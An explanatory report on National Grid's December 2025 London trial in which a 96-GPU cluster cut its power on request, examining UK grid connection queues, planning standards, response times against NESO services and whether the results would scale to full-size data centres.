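# What National Grid's London data centre flexibility trial means for UK grid connections

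## Why do data centres in Britain wait years for a grid connection?

A data centre is a building full of computers, and the largest ones now planned would each draw as much electricity as a city. Before it can run, a data centre needs a grid connection, which includes the cables, transformers and switchgear that join it to the public network and an agreement on how much power it may take. Projects in Britain wait up to eight years for a connection, according to a statement by the technology trade body techUK in WiredGov's *Ofgem outlines next steps for demand connections reforms* (2026).

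In December 2025, National Grid, the American research institute EPRI and several technology companies ran a trial in which a cluster of AI chips in London cut its power use on request. They argued that data centres able to do this should get larger connections, and get them sooner. How much this could shorten the wait depends on what causes it.

### Who owns and who operates the grid

National Grid owns power lines but no longer operates the electricity system, although many people still use its name for the whole grid. Its subsidiary National Grid Electricity Transmission (NGET) owns the high-voltage network in England and Wales, and two other companies own the Scottish parts. In October 2024 the government bought the National Grid business that balances supply and demand and turned it into a public body, the National Energy System Operator (NESO). NESO also runs the process for connecting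 to the high-voltage network across Great Britain, while Northern Ireland has a separate grid.

Distribution companies own the lower-voltage networks that serve homes and most businesses. Many smaller data centres connect to these, while the biggest usually connect straight to the transmission network. Ofgem, the energy regulator, licenses the network companies and approves changes to the industry's rules. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ) sets policy. According to the UK government's *Accelerating electricity network connections for strategic demand* (2026), a December 2025 law lets ministers and Ofgem amend the connection rules directly for a limited time, and change the order in which projects connect.

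NGET cannot turn a large customer away, because it is legally obliged to connect customers who ask. National Grid acknowledges this obligation in *Tees Dock Substation*, its web page for a project on Teesside. But NGET can offer a connection date after the necessary work is finished, which may be many years away.

### How planners assess a large application

Developers apply to NESO for a transmission connection, and NESO prepares the offer with the company that owns the local network. For a distribution connection, they apply to the distribution company, which brings in NESO if the project could affect the transmission system. Under recent reforms, a transmission project must show progress on land and planning before it can get a confirmed agreement. NESO stopped taking new transmission applications at the end of June 2025 and will take future ones in batches, probably twice a year. In its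 June *Connect Update* (2026), Ofgem said it expected the next window in the last quarter of 2026.

Engineers then add the site to a model of the network. On the transmission system, they have to follow NESO's *National Electricity Transmission System Security and Quality of Supply Standard* (SQSS, 2026). They start from "group demand" rather than average use. Group demand is in effect the highest demand they expect from all the customers on one part of the network. They use a lower figure, the demand expected during the maintenance season, only when they study a planned outage nearby.

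With demand set at that level, the engineers check that no equipment carries more than its rating, that voltages stay within limits and that the system remains stable. They repeat the check with one circuit out for maintenance, and again after a sudden fault. The fault check applies the N-1 planning rule, which requires the system to keep working after the loss of any one major component.

The larger the group, the more of its supply must survive the fault. A group of 60 to 300 megawatts (MW) may lose up to 20 MW immediately if full supply returns within three hours. A group of 300 to 1,500 MW must keep its full supply, except that it may lose up to 60 MW for a minute if this saves a significant amount of money. A group above 1,500 MW must keep its full supply even if the fault happens while another circuit is already out. A 500 MW data centre with its own supply point therefore needs enough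 spare equipment to carry essentially all 500 MW after a fault, however rare the fault is.

The engineers also test the main network beyond the local substation, at winter peak demand and against harsher faults, including the loss of both circuits on a single line of pylons.

If any check fails, the planners work out what reinforcement would fix the problem. This may be an extra transformer, a new substation or a stronger line many miles away. For a firm connection, the connection date offered depends on when the network company expects to finish that work. *Curate* (2026), a consultation on data centre applications by the regulator Ofgem, explains that planners also have to make room for and sequence the projects already in the queue, whether or not anyone will ever build them. A new applicant may therefore wait for reinforcement that would be unnecessary if some of the projects ahead dropped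 out.

*Power-Flexible AI Factories* (2026), by the London trial partners Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius, says that grid planners are "statutorily required" to assume that large industrial loads will draw their peak capacity, even in extreme conditions such as a winter evening peak. This describes the normal method fairly but overstates the law. The duty to follow the SQSS comes from binding conditions in the companies' licences, and no Act of Parliament lays down the peak assumption itself.

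The assumption does not always hold, either. Under the SQSS, a customer may ask for a different connection design, for example to suit an unusual pattern of demand. The design must not weaken the main network or stop a network company from meeting its other obligations. It also must not raise other customers' costs or make their supply less secure, unless they agree. Ofgem also says that the current rules do not, in principle, prevent network operators from tailoring an offer to a particular customer.

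The partners have a better case on a narrower point, the planning rules. Li and Awad note in *SQSS modification GSR029 P2/7 Alignment*, a set of slides from when the system operator was part of National Grid, that the demand rules in the SQSS do not allow the use of commercial contracts. A planner applying the standard design therefore cannot count a paid promise to cut demand as a replacement for a circuit. The distribution companies work to a separate standard, P2/7, and NESO (2022) warned that the differences between the two could lead to uncoordinated or inefficient investment. NESO's proposal to align them, *GSR029*, includes a review of how far planners may rely on customers' demand cuts and on storage. It was still with an industry working group in December 2025, three and a half years after it was submitted.

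### Firm, non-firm and phased connections

The tests above lead to a firm connection, which is designed to supply the customer's full capacity at any time, including during standard faults. With a non-firm connection, the customer accepts that the network may restrict its supply when capacity is short. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius note that this curtailment can reach 100% of the customer's demand and is typically unpaid. In return, the customer can usually connect sooner, because not all the reinforcement has to be finished first. A phased, or ramped, connection starts at a lower capacity and rises in agreed steps, typically over several years, which suits the many data centres that take time to fill with equipment.

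A simplified example shows the difference. Suppose a substation has two transformers that can carry 240 MW each, and that existing customers draw 180 MW at peak. A developer asks for another 100 MW, which would take the peak to 280 MW. With both transformers working there is plenty of room. If one fails, the other can carry only 240 MW, so the substation is 40 MW short. (The example leaves out the small losses that the SQSS tolerates and the tests with a second circuit out.)

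To get a firm 100 MW connection, the developer has to wait for a third transformer. The data centre could connect now at the full 100 MW on a non-firm basis, but it would have to shed 40 MW if a transformer failed at peak. It could instead phase the connection, taking 60 MW now and the rest once the third transformer is ready. It could also combine the two, with 60 MW firm and 40 MW non-firm until then. All these options assume that the wider network can deliver the power to the substation, which is often the difficulty.

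### The size of the queue

The demand queue is the list of projects waiting for a connection to draw power from the grid. According to Ofgem, it tripled from 41 gigawatts (GW) in November 2024 to 125 GW in June 2025. Almost all the growth was in the transmission queue, which went from 17 GW to 97 GW (96 GW according to the UK government). The distribution queue grew from 24 GW to 29 GW. For comparison, peak demand in Great Britain was 45 GW in 2025/26.

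Official figures for the data centres in the queue range from about 50 GW to more than 80 GW, mainly because they do not all count the same thing. The lowest comes from a voluntary survey that NESO began in November 2025, which found about 140 data centres at transmission level alone, totalling roughly 50 GW. Ofgem's figure of 73 GW, from July 2026, covers around 315 projects. techUK's *Ofgem details proposals to remove speculation from the demand connections queue* (2026) confirms that this total includes both transmission and distribution. Ofgem could also draw on better data by then, including a compulsory request for information that NESO sent to transmission projects in March 2026.

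The highest figure, "at least 80GWs", comes from a press release Ofgem issued the same day as its consultation. Ofgem also gives the 73 GW figure in the release and does not explain the gap. The lower figure is safer to use because Ofgem supports it with a count of projects and a breakdown by size. The 206 projects of 100 MW or more account for 93% of the capacity in the queue, while the 58 smallest, all under 50 MW, account for about 2%.

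There seems to be no newer official count. Anthony at GridteamAI (2026), in *Britain's data centre boom is a queue*, a construction newsletter of 20 November, still used 73 GW and compared it with official figures for what already exists. About 2 GW of data centre capacity had a connection in 2025, and NESO forecasts 8.7 GW for 2036. On that forecast, most of the capacity now in the queue will not connect within ten years. NESO expects the pipeline to overstate peak data centre demand significantly.

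### What causes the delay

Ofgem calls the time it takes to build networks or generation "a key source of delay" for projects that are otherwise well advanced. It also blames non-viable projects for holding these up, a problem that needs a different remedy.

The network is slow to build, which the UK government attributes partly to decades of underinvestment, and some data centres need new infrastructure before they can connect. For example, National Grid has proposed a 400 kilovolt substation with over 1 GW of capacity at Dorman Point, on the Teesworks industrial estate east of Middlesbrough. It would supply a private electricity network serving a new data centre, along with a large battery. In its *Tees Dock Substation Submission Summary* (2026), National Grid told Ofgem that the existing transmission network cannot take the new connection without overloading.

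Surveys began in spring 2026, and National Grid applied for outline planning permission in September. In October it exchanged an agreement to lease 73 acres. It plans to consult the public on the detailed design in spring 2027, then submit a second planning application. Work on the ground would start in autumn or winter 2027 at the earliest. *National Grid plans massive new substation to support Teesside data center plans* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that the first 1,440 megavolt-amperes (nearly the same number of megawatts for a data centre) should be available by the end of 2029. That is about three and a half years after the surveys began, and the customer had signed its contract before they started.

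This is a fairly easy case. The landowner wants the substation, high-voltage lines already cross the site, and the authorities have decided that the project does not need a full environmental impact assessment. National Grid also tried to avoid slow legal procedures. *Tees Dock Substation* (2026), its fuller submission to Ofgem, estimates that compulsory purchase of land would add 12 to 24 months. National Grid considered only sites that would not need a development consent order, the national form of planning permission for major infrastructure, because a decision on one takes 16 to 18 months after the preparatory work. It also chose a more compact type of switchgear, partly to fit the land the owner was willing to provide.

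However, National Grid reports that it came under pressure to connect the customer as early as possible and changed the contract to allow an earlier, non-firm start. The main commercial use of non-firm terms is to let a customer start before the reinforcement is complete.

Other sites can wait longer. In Teesworks' *New joint venture to develop largest private wire network in UK*, the estate's chairman, Chris Musgrave, says that a new or expanded direct grid connection can take up to ten years. He was promoting the estate's private network as a quicker alternative, so the figure is best read as an upper limit. Ofgem has counted around 117 active enquiries and applications for gas network connections, and understands that most come from data centres hoping to start up before their electricity connection is ready.

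Generation is a separate problem, because a new substation carries power but does not produce any. Ofgem mentions networks and generation together and does not estimate how much delay each causes. A shortage of network capacity is local, so a site fifty miles away may not face it. A shortage of generation would affect the whole country, most likely on a cold, still evening when demand is high and wind farms produce little. If half of the 73 GW connected and ran at full power, peak demand would rise by about 80%.

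Plenty of companies want to build power plants. The UK government reports that the recent reforms pushed back more than 300 GW of generation and storage projects as surplus to its plans for 2030 and 2035. But these projects also need grid connections and time to build, and wind and solar farms cannot guarantee output on the evenings when demand is highest.

The third cause is speculation. Ofgem calls a project speculative if it has no credible end user, or if the developer does not seem to have the intention and ability to complete it. It calls a project non-viable if it is unlikely to connect for other reasons, such as a lack of finance or planning permission.

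Firms have a strong incentive to join the queue, because applying has cost little more than the studies and paperwork, while land becomes far more valuable once it has planning permission and a grid connection. Some firms specialise in preparing sites to sell, and can hold places for many sites and make a good return by selling one or two. Serious developers also apply in several places in case one application is refused or delayed. Between May 2024 and August 2025, developers of at least 9 GW of transmission-level battery projects changed their applications to data centres, which added to the data centre queue.

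Ofgem has not published a count of speculative projects, but it infers that there is a "material volume" of them from these incentives, the make-up of the queue and its talks with the industry. The cost of building everything in the queue supports that view. At Ofgem's average of £9.5 million per megawatt, it would come to £693 billion, or about 23% of the UK's annual economic output. That is more than the roughly $650 billion that Ofgem says Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together were expected to spend on AI infrastructure worldwide in 2026.

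Projects that never get built still delay others, because network companies spend scarce engineering time on them and may plan reinforcement that nobody will use. Removing them can give the remaining projects earlier connection dates. Ofgem says the wider connection reforms have already moved around 7.8 GW of projects forward by an average of six years. It hopes the fee and progress checks it now proposes for data centres will have a similar effect on demand projects. The gain will be smallest in places like Dorman Point, where the existing network cannot serve even the customer that already has a contract.

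## What did the London trial test, and what did it find?

A non-firm connection suits a data centre only if the data centre can run on less than full power when the network is short of capacity. When National Grid announced the London trial, it argued that flexible data centres could reduce the need for new infrastructure, provided it could be more confident that they would lower their demand when required. The trial tested whether a cluster of AI chips could cut its power use on instruction, how fast it could respond, and what happened to its most important jobs when it did.

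### The cluster and its backers

The tests ran for five days in December 2025 at a new London data centre that was just coming into service. It belongs to Nebius, a company that sells AI computing over the cloud. The tests used a cluster of 96 NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip that does most AI computing, in three racks of 32. The cluster's IT load, which includes the GPUs and the ordinary processors, storage and network equipment around them but not cooling, was about 130 kW, or roughly as much as 400 British homes draw.

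Emerald AI, a start-up based in Washington DC, supplied the control software, Emerald Conductor. EPRI and NGET chose the instructions and sent them remotely. The trial was part of DCFlex, an EPRI programme that tests flexible data centres in the field. National Grid belongs to DCFlex through the Network Innovation Allowance, an Ofgem scheme that funds innovation projects.

The companies had an interest in a good result. National Grid's March 2026 press release announcing the findings, *UK-first trial of AI Grid Technology*, discloses that the company's investment arm and NVIDIA's have both put money into Emerald AI. Thirteen of the trial report's 19 authors work for Emerald AI, which also built the portal for sending instructions and collected the power readings. Nebius supplied readings from its own meters as a check, but every organisation that published the results had taken part in the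 trial, and NESO was not a partner.

### The jobs on the chips

Emerald AI and Nebius picked jobs that resemble commercial AI work. The ones that Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius list in the trial report are all fine-tuning, in which a developer takes a finished model and trains it further:

- GPT OSS 20B, a language model from OpenAI (supervised fine-tuning)
- Llama 3, a language model from Meta, in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation)
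- Llama 4 Scout 17B, a Meta model that handles both text and images (supervised fine-tuning)
- Qwen 2.5-7B VL, an Alibaba Cloud model that analyses text, charts, images and video (supervised fine-tuning)

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model on examples of good answers, while direct preference optimisation trains it on pairs of answers in which one is marked as better.

Fine-tuning is fairly easy to interrupt because nobody is waiting for an immediate reply, and the software periodically saves its progress so that a stopped job can resume from the last save. NVIDIA's *Blowing Off Steam* also describes the high-priority jobs as simulated, which suggests that no paying customer depended on them.

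A scheduler drew jobs from the list at random and started a new one whenever chips became free. Some jobs started and finished several times an hour, so the cluster's power use kept changing even when nobody had asked for a cut. Conductor had to hold the cluster to a power target without knowing in advance which jobs would start or when.

### What an instruction specified

EPRI and NGET entered each instruction, or dispatch event, on the portal. A dispatch event set five things:

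- how much notice the cluster would get
- how far its power should fall, in kilowatts or as a percentage
- how quickly it should get there
- how long it should stay there
- how quickly it could return to normal

An instruction might be to cut power by 30% within one minute, hold that level for 15 minutes, and return to full power over the next five.

EPRI and NGET sent 22 dispatch events over the five days. These contained more than 200 power targets, because a single event can include a series of changes. For instance, a signal that changes every five minutes sets 12 targets an hour. EPRI and NGET sent some events with no notice and allowed no time for a gradual reduction.

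The surprise events were one of the main advances on earlier work. Earlier studies had mostly used scheduled events at times of peak demand, according to *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers* (Williams, Colangelo and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up paper on the London trial. In an earlier test in May 2025, Emerald AI cut the power of a cluster in Phoenix, Arizona, by 25% for three hours on a hot day (NVIDIA, *Emerald AI Showcases How Grid-Flexible AI Factories Unlock Latent Capacity*).

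### How Emerald Conductor cuts power

Conductor sits between the grid company and the cluster. It first converts the grid company's instruction into a limit in kilowatts. If the cluster is drawing 130 kW and the instruction is to cut by 30%, the new limit is 91 kW.

It then needs a measure of the cluster's power use. An NVIDIA tool reports the power of each GPU every few seconds or faster, but leaves out the processors, storage and network equipment in the same rack. Nebius's rack meters covered everything, but gave readings only every 20 seconds or every minute. Emerald AI therefore built a model that estimates the whole rack's power from the GPU readings, and used the rack meters to train and check it.

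Conductor next predicts how each job will respond, since jobs differ in how much power they use and how much they save when slowed or paused. It builds a library of these patterns, which Emerald AI calls "power signatures", and refines it as jobs run. With good predictions, Conductor can work out a suitable set of cuts in advance instead of making a cut, waiting for the readings and trying again.

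Finally, Conductor chooses which jobs to slow down. It takes their priorities from SLURM, the program that allocated jobs to chips on this cluster, and sorts them into tiers by how flexible each one is. It can slow a job by capping the power of the GPUs running it, or it can pause or delay the job. It starts with the low-priority jobs and repeats the whole process as jobs finish and new ones begin.

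When Conductor protects some jobs, it has to cut power to the others by much more than the headline percentage. If top-priority jobs use half of the 130 kW and keep all of it, a 30% reduction in the total means cutting 39 kW from the other half, which is 60% of what those jobs were using. A 40% reduction means cutting their power by 80%. A cluster with more urgent work could not cut as far without slowing some of that work.

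### Following a changing target

Two of the tests checked whether the cluster could follow a changing target. One replayed a "TV pickup", the surge in demand when millions of viewers put the kettle on during a break in a programme. The partners chose the surge from England's match against Germany at the Euro 2020 football tournament, which they put at nearly 1 GW. It seems to have come at half-time, when NESO recorded a rise of about 1 GW, compared with 1.6 GW after full time. NVIDIA also places it at half-time. The partners say it followed a penalty shootout, but the match did not have one.

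The cluster received a series of targets that mirrored the historical demand curve, and its power fell as the simulated demand rose. High-priority jobs ran at close to their normal speed, while some lower-priority jobs slowed down briefly. The partners describe this as "effectively neutralising" the increase on the local substation, but the scale was tiny. NESO equates 1.6 GW to 888,000 kettles, or 1.8 kW each, so even the trial's deepest cut, 40%, would offset only about 29 kettles.

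This test also provides little evidence about emergencies, because NESO can forecast a TV pickup and its engineers can line up supplies beforehand. Before England's opening match at the 2026 World Cup, NESO forecast a rise of up to 800 MW. At half-time in the Euro 2024 final, hydropower met 700 MW of a 1,300 MW surge and batteries met 300 MW, according to Current±'s *Energy demand saw rapid 1300MW pick up during Euro 2024 football final*. A data centre that can follow a planned demand curve could help manage such surges.

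In the other test, the cluster adjusted its power use to follow a signal of the carbon intensity of British electricity, meaning the emissions from each unit generated. Carbon intensity varies through the day with the wind, the sun, imports and the use of gas-fired power stations. The signal changed every five minutes, and the cluster used less power when carbon intensity was high and more when it was low. The partners report that the cluster kept up with the signal throughout, which shows fine control over many small adjustments. The effect on emissions would depend on how much work the cluster could move to cleaner hours.

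### Sudden cuts

In the trial's best-known test, EPRI and NGET replayed the power loss of 9 August 2019, when lightning hit a transmission line north of London and more than a million customers lost their supply. They sent an emergency instruction without warning, and the cluster cut its power use by 30% within 40 seconds. In a separate test, also without warning, they asked for a 40% cut. This took about a minute, and the partners say the highest-priority jobs kept up their performance.

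EPRI and NGET also sent four events in ten hours without telling Emerald AI their timing, depth or duration in advance. Two required immediate cuts, and the cluster completed one in under 30 seconds and the other in 70 seconds. The other two events lasted several hours, and the cluster kept to its targets throughout.

The partners report 100% compliance with all the targets and with the limits on how quickly power could rise or fall. The score is hard to interpret for the surprise cuts. No cluster can respond instantly to an instruction with no ramp time, and this one took from under 30 seconds to 70 seconds. The scoring must have allowed some delay, but neither the trial report nor the follow-up paper specifies how much, or how close to the target the power had to be.

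The timings depend mainly on the GPU readings and Emerald AI's model. A rack meter that reports every 20 seconds gives only two or three readings during a 40-second cut. That is enough to confirm the power fell, but not to time the fall to within a few seconds.

### Would the cluster have helped in 2019?

The British grid runs at a frequency of 50 hertz (Hz), which falls when generation drops below demand. At 48.8 Hz, automatic equipment starts disconnecting customers to prevent a wider collapse. *Technical Report on the events of 9 August 2019* (2019), by National Grid ESO, then the system operator and NESO's predecessor, records the event second by second. The table counts from the lightning strike at 16:52:33 and adds the times when the London cluster would have finished cutting its power use if it had received its instruction at the moment of the strike.

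| Time after the strike | Event |
|---|---|
| About 1 second | 1,481 MW of generation lost; automatic response begins |
| 11 seconds | At least 650 MW of response delivered |
| 25 seconds | Frequency stops falling, at 49.1 Hz |
| 31 seconds | 900 MW of response delivered |
| *40 seconds* | *London cluster completes its 30% cut* |
| 45 seconds | Frequency recovers to 49.2 Hz |
| 58 seconds | A gas turbine at Little Barford power station trips, losing another 210 MW |
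| *70 seconds* | *London cluster completes its slowest surprise cut* |
| 76 seconds | Frequency reaches 48.8 Hz; 931 MW of demand disconnected |
| 85 seconds | A second gas turbine trips, losing another 187 MW |
| 4 minutes 42 seconds | Frequency returns to 50 Hz |

The partners argue that a 40-second cut could help stop the frequency from collapsing. In 2019, it would have been too late for the first fall, which automatic services had already stopped 15 seconds earlier. It could have helped with the second, because National Grid ESO had used all its reserves and the frequency was still recovering slowly when the gas turbine tripped. Data centres with a combined load of 700 MW, each cutting by 30%, would have offset the 210 MW lost from that turbine. The frequency might then have kept recovering, without the customers being disconnected.

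This assumes, however, that the instruction went out at the moment of the strike. The automatic services reacted when their equipment sensed the change in frequency, whereas the London cluster acted only on a message from the portal. National Grid ESO began to instruct its reserve units at about 16:53, some 27 seconds after the strike. If the data centres had received their instructions then, a 40-second cut would have finished nine seconds before the disconnection, and a 70-second cut about 20 seconds after it.

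The trial report also understates how long the losses took. It says two large plants, the Hornsea offshore wind farm and Little Barford, lost 1.38 GW between them "within seconds". National Grid ESO's interim report gives the same total, 1,378 MW, and also puts the losses within seconds of each other. In the final report, that figure is the sum of four losses spread over almost a minute and a half. The two plants lost 981 MW at once and the other 397 MW when the gas turbines tripped. About 500 MW of small generators also disconnected in the first second or so. The timing matters because the slow second stage is when a data centre like this one could have been useful.

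### Is it as fast as a battery?

NESO requires providers of its fastest services, Dynamic Containment and Dynamic Moderation, to start responding within half a second and reach full output within one second, according to its *Dynamic Services (DC/DM/DR)*. These requirements do not support the claim in the partners' summary that the 40-second cut showed "a reflex speed comparable to industrial battery storage".

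Batteries can meet that standard. Relton's *A milestone moment* describes the first real use of Dynamic Containment, less than a day after its launch, when a cable importing 1,000 MW failed. The service then consisted of 139 MW of batteries, which responded in under a second.

NESO also buys slower services. *Static Firm Frequency Response (SFFR)* allows 30 seconds from when the frequency reaches 49.7 Hz. *Quick Reserve* allows one minute from the start of an instruction, and *Slow Reserve* allows 15 minutes. The table compares these limits with the London results on speed alone.

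| NESO service | What starts it | Full delivery within | 30% cut in 40 seconds | Slowest surprise cut, 70 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Containment and Dynamic Moderation | Change in frequency | 1 second | Too slow | Too slow |
| Dynamic Regulation | Change in frequency | 10 seconds | Too slow | Too slow |
| Static Firm Frequency Response | Frequency reaching 49.7 Hz | 30 seconds | Too slow | Too slow |
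| Quick Reserve | Instruction | 1 minute | Fast enough | Too slow |
| Slow Reserve | Instruction | 15 minutes | Fast enough | Fast enough |

The cluster's fastest cut, in under 30 seconds, was quick enough for the static service. But NESO requires providers of that service to have a relay that triggers the response automatically when the frequency falls too low, and the London trial did not test one. A data centre could presumably install one, which would also remove the delay in sending a message.

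Besides speed, the static service and both reserve services require at least 1 MW, about 19 times what the London cluster could offer with a 40% cut. Quick Reserve also requires a power reading every second, so Nebius's rack meters would not have qualified.

In the follow-up paper, Williams and colleagues more modestly compare the 40-second response to "some reserve, emergency demand response, and other fast grid support programs", and do not mention batteries. This comparison fits the evidence better because the cluster responded at about the speed of Quick Reserve, which is useful after the first seconds of an emergency but cannot replace the services that act during those seconds.

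A data centre may not need to respond as fast as a battery to get an earlier connection, because the faults that limit connections are often local. In the earlier substation example, the 100 MW non-firm data centre had to shed 40 MW if a transformer failed at peak, a 40% cut that is as deep as any in the London trial. Shedding that load within a minute would be soon enough only if the other transformer, rated at 240 MW, could carry 280 MW until then. The trial did not simulate this kind of fault, which is closer to the problem network planners face than a national loss of generation is.

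### Holding a cut for hours

EPRI and NGET also asked for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours, because a failed transformer can take a long time to repair and cold, still weather can strain the whole system for hours. The partners report that the cluster stayed on target for the full period each time, partly by moving low-priority work to off-peak hours.

The longest test was a 10% cut held for just over ten hours. The highest-priority jobs kept 98.8% of their normal throughput, the amount of work done in a given time. The result is encouraging, but it comes from the smallest of the long cuts and covers only the jobs that Conductor was trying to protect. If the high-priority jobs used half the power, for example, the others had to give up only a fifth of theirs. Holding a 40% cut for as long would take far more power from the low-priority jobs, and they would need longer to catch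 up on delayed work.

Here the comparison with batteries is more favourable to the data centre. The partners say that a battery can typically supply power for two to four hours. In the ten-hour test, a battery with enough storage to replace the 13 kW saving for four hours would have run out with six hours to go, while the cluster had no store of energy to exhaust. But a battery lets a data centre keep working at full speed until it runs out, whereas the cluster reduced its demand by doing less work. How disruptive a long cut is therefore depends on how much of a data centre's work its customers are willing to see delayed.

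### Where the published accounts differ

The partners' accounts of the trial differ on how many events it included. National Grid reported more than 200 simulated "grid events" in its press release, a figure Adshead repeated in *Computer Weekly*. The trial report lists 22 dispatch events, which together contained more than 200 power targets. Williams and colleagues give both figures, with "200+ distinct" events in their introduction and 22 in their description of the experiment. The lower figure better reflects how often EPRI and NGET sent the cluster an instruction.

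The trial report lists only fine-tuning jobs, while the follow-up paper adds batch inference, running a finished model on a large set of requests when nobody needs the answers immediately. Neither account of the London tests includes a live chatbot or any other service with users waiting for a reply.

The reported response times vary more. The press release says the cluster shed 30% of its load in "roughly 30 seconds", and NVIDIA's case study also gives 30 seconds. The trial report, the follow-up paper and a later National Grid web page all put the limit at 40 seconds. The shorter time may come from the faster of two surprise cuts. The trial report times these cuts at under 30 seconds and about 70 seconds, while Williams and colleagues, who appear to describe the same pair, give less than 40 seconds and one minute.

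The trial report says the 40% cut took "roughly one minute", while NVIDIA's case study says "under a minute". These differences are small, but they fall close to NESO's limits. The static frequency service allows 30 seconds, so a cut that takes 40 would be too slow. Quick Reserve allows 60 seconds, so a cut that takes 70 would miss the limit.

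## Would the results hold at a full-size data centre?

A 100 MW data centre would draw about 770 times as much power as the London cluster. Emerald AI, EPRI, National Grid and Nebius acknowledge that "130 kW is a pilot" and that the market needs hundreds of megawatts. But they argue that the same control logic can scale to megawatts and beyond, and name cooling as the main complication at 100 MW.

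The argument that the results would hold at a full-size data centre is most convincing for the chips. A large site must also cool its building and meet customers' deadlines, and the London trial provides little evidence about either.

### Controlling more chips

Each chip follows its own power cap, however many chips the site has. Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues (2025), in *Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets*, tested caps on jobs of different sizes during the earlier trial in Phoenix, Arizona, and found that the number of chips a job used made little difference to how much a cap slowed it. At London's ratio of power to chips, a 100 MW site would hold 60,000 to 70,000 chips, and sending caps to that many is a familiar engineering problem. If the site ran thousands of small jobs, its power use would also be steadier than the London cluster's, because the effects of jobs starting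 and finishing at random would mostly cancel out.

However, large sites sometimes run large jobs. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), a University of Alberta review with no authors from the trial partners, gives the example of Llama 3 405B, a language model trained on 16,000 chips. The chips on such a job have to stay synchronised, so slowing some of them holds up the rest, and Conductor would have to slow or pause the whole job. That could cut power use very deeply, but if the job filled the site, Conductor would have no other, less urgent work to slow instead.

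Idle equipment also limits how far a site can cut, because it still uses power. Mughees and colleagues put this idle use at 20–25% of full load. If half of a site's power goes to jobs that must not slow down, pausing everything else saves at most 40% of the total, the same as the deepest cut in the London trial. If those jobs take 70% of the power, the limit falls to about 23%. To cut further, the operator would have to switch equipment off.

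### Cooling and the rest of the building

A network company needs to know how much power a data centre draws at its connection point. The London results cover only the IT load, which leaves out cooling and losses in the building's electrical equipment. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy use divided by the energy its IT equipment uses. Mughees and colleagues calculate that, at a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2, overhead accounts for 9–17% of the site's total energy use.

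In the earlier substation example, a 100 MW data centre had to shed 40 MW when a transformer failed at peak. With a PUE of 1.2, its IT equipment would draw about 83 MW. If the cooling kept running at the same rate for the first few minutes, the IT load would have to fall by 48% to cut the site's total draw by 40 MW. Even with a PUE of 1.1, it would have to fall by 44%, more than any cut attempted in the London trial.

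Cooling demand should drop later, as the chips give off less heat, but the delay depends on the cooling plant's design. The partners say Conductor can account for cooling limits when selecting which jobs to slow. Williams and colleagues also write that large sites will need to manage computing, cooling and power equipment together. A large site would usually have backup batteries, which could cover the first minute while the jobs slow.

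A real fault can also affect a data centre directly, without a message through a portal. When a power line fails, the voltage dips nearby, and a data centre's protection equipment may switch the whole building to backup power. Mughees and colleagues describe a line fault in Northern Virginia in July 2024 that led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand. Another fault in the area, in July 2026, disconnected more than 3,000 MW and raised the regional voltage.

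A network company that relies on a flexible data centre therefore needs it to cut its demand by the agreed amount and not to disconnect its whole load unprompted. The partners report no test of how the London cluster behaves during a voltage dip, and a 130 kW cluster is too small to disturb the grid if it disconnects.

### Whose jobs would slow down?

Emerald AI and Nebius chose the jobs for the London trial, which let them make sure some of the work could be delayed. A commercial site has to run whatever its customers bring. If many of them run chatbots or other live services, the operator may have much less work it can slow down. Mughees and colleagues call live inference "effectively non-dispatchable", because an operator generally cannot delay a user's request without breaking its promises on response time.

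The partners say the lower-priority jobs that Conductor slowed or postponed in London still met their service terms. But they give no throughput figure for these jobs, and neither account of the trial specifies how much delay the terms allowed.

The Phoenix trial shows how generous such terms can be. Colangelo and colleagues sorted jobs into four tiers:

| Tier | Largest permitted loss of throughput, averaged over three to six hours |
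|---|---|
| Flex 0 | None |
| Flex 1 | 10% |
| Flex 2 | 25% |
| Flex 3 | 50% |

A Flex 3 job could therefore run at half speed for six hours without breaching its terms. The researchers used four mixes of jobs, in which Flex 3 jobs occupied between 44% and 63% of the servers. They set the tiers with advice from industry partners, but the trial did not measure how many paying customers would choose the most flexible tier.

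The company that signs the grid connection agreement may not control the jobs. Some data centre companies are landlords that provide a building, power and cooling, while the tenants install and run their own computers. A cloud company such as Nebius owns the computers but rents them out, and its customers decide what to run. It could cap the power of a rented chip, but this might slow the jobs of a customer who has paid for full speed. It also needs customers to tell it which jobs are urgent.

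Colangelo and colleagues acknowledge that some customers may refuse to have their work slowed, and say contracts will need to offer lower prices or better access to chips in return. Emerald AI's commercial product depends on customers agreeing to such delays. It sorts jobs by how much delay each customer will tolerate, according to *The fix for AI's power problem is turning it down* (Dina, 2026).

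None of this arose in the London trial. Williams and colleagues describe the cluster as "operating under production conditions", but EPRI's *Data Center Flexible Load Initiative (DCFlex)*, a summary of the research programme, explains that Nebius's cluster was out of active production for the tests, so no customer had to agree to a slower service.

### Who had a stake, and who checked?

National Grid and NVIDIA have both invested in Emerald AI, so they stand to gain if its software sells. NVIDIA also sells chips for new data centres, and long waits for a grid connection can delay those sales. National Grid had publicly argued for flexible data centres before the tests began.

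On 31 March 2026, the same month the London results came out, Emerald AI announced a $25 million funding round that included NVIDIA's venture arm, according to Fortune (2026). In August it raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.05 billion, with NVIDIA again among the investors. Dina reports that twelve Fortune Global 500 companies now own part of Emerald AI.

The readings could be accurate despite these interests, and the surprise events and Nebius's rack meters were useful safeguards. But none of the partners mentions an outside auditor. Williams and colleagues have submitted their follow-up paper to the IEEE, an engineering association that publishes journals, and the Phoenix study has already appeared in the journal *Nature Energy*. Journal reviewers can question a study's methods and reasoning, but they do not normally repeat the measurements.

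The trial was also short. The system succeeded in all 22 dispatch events, which is a good start, but a system that failed one time in eight would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same. A planner who wants to rely on a data centre instead of a third transformer would need a much longer record.

### The Phoenix trial

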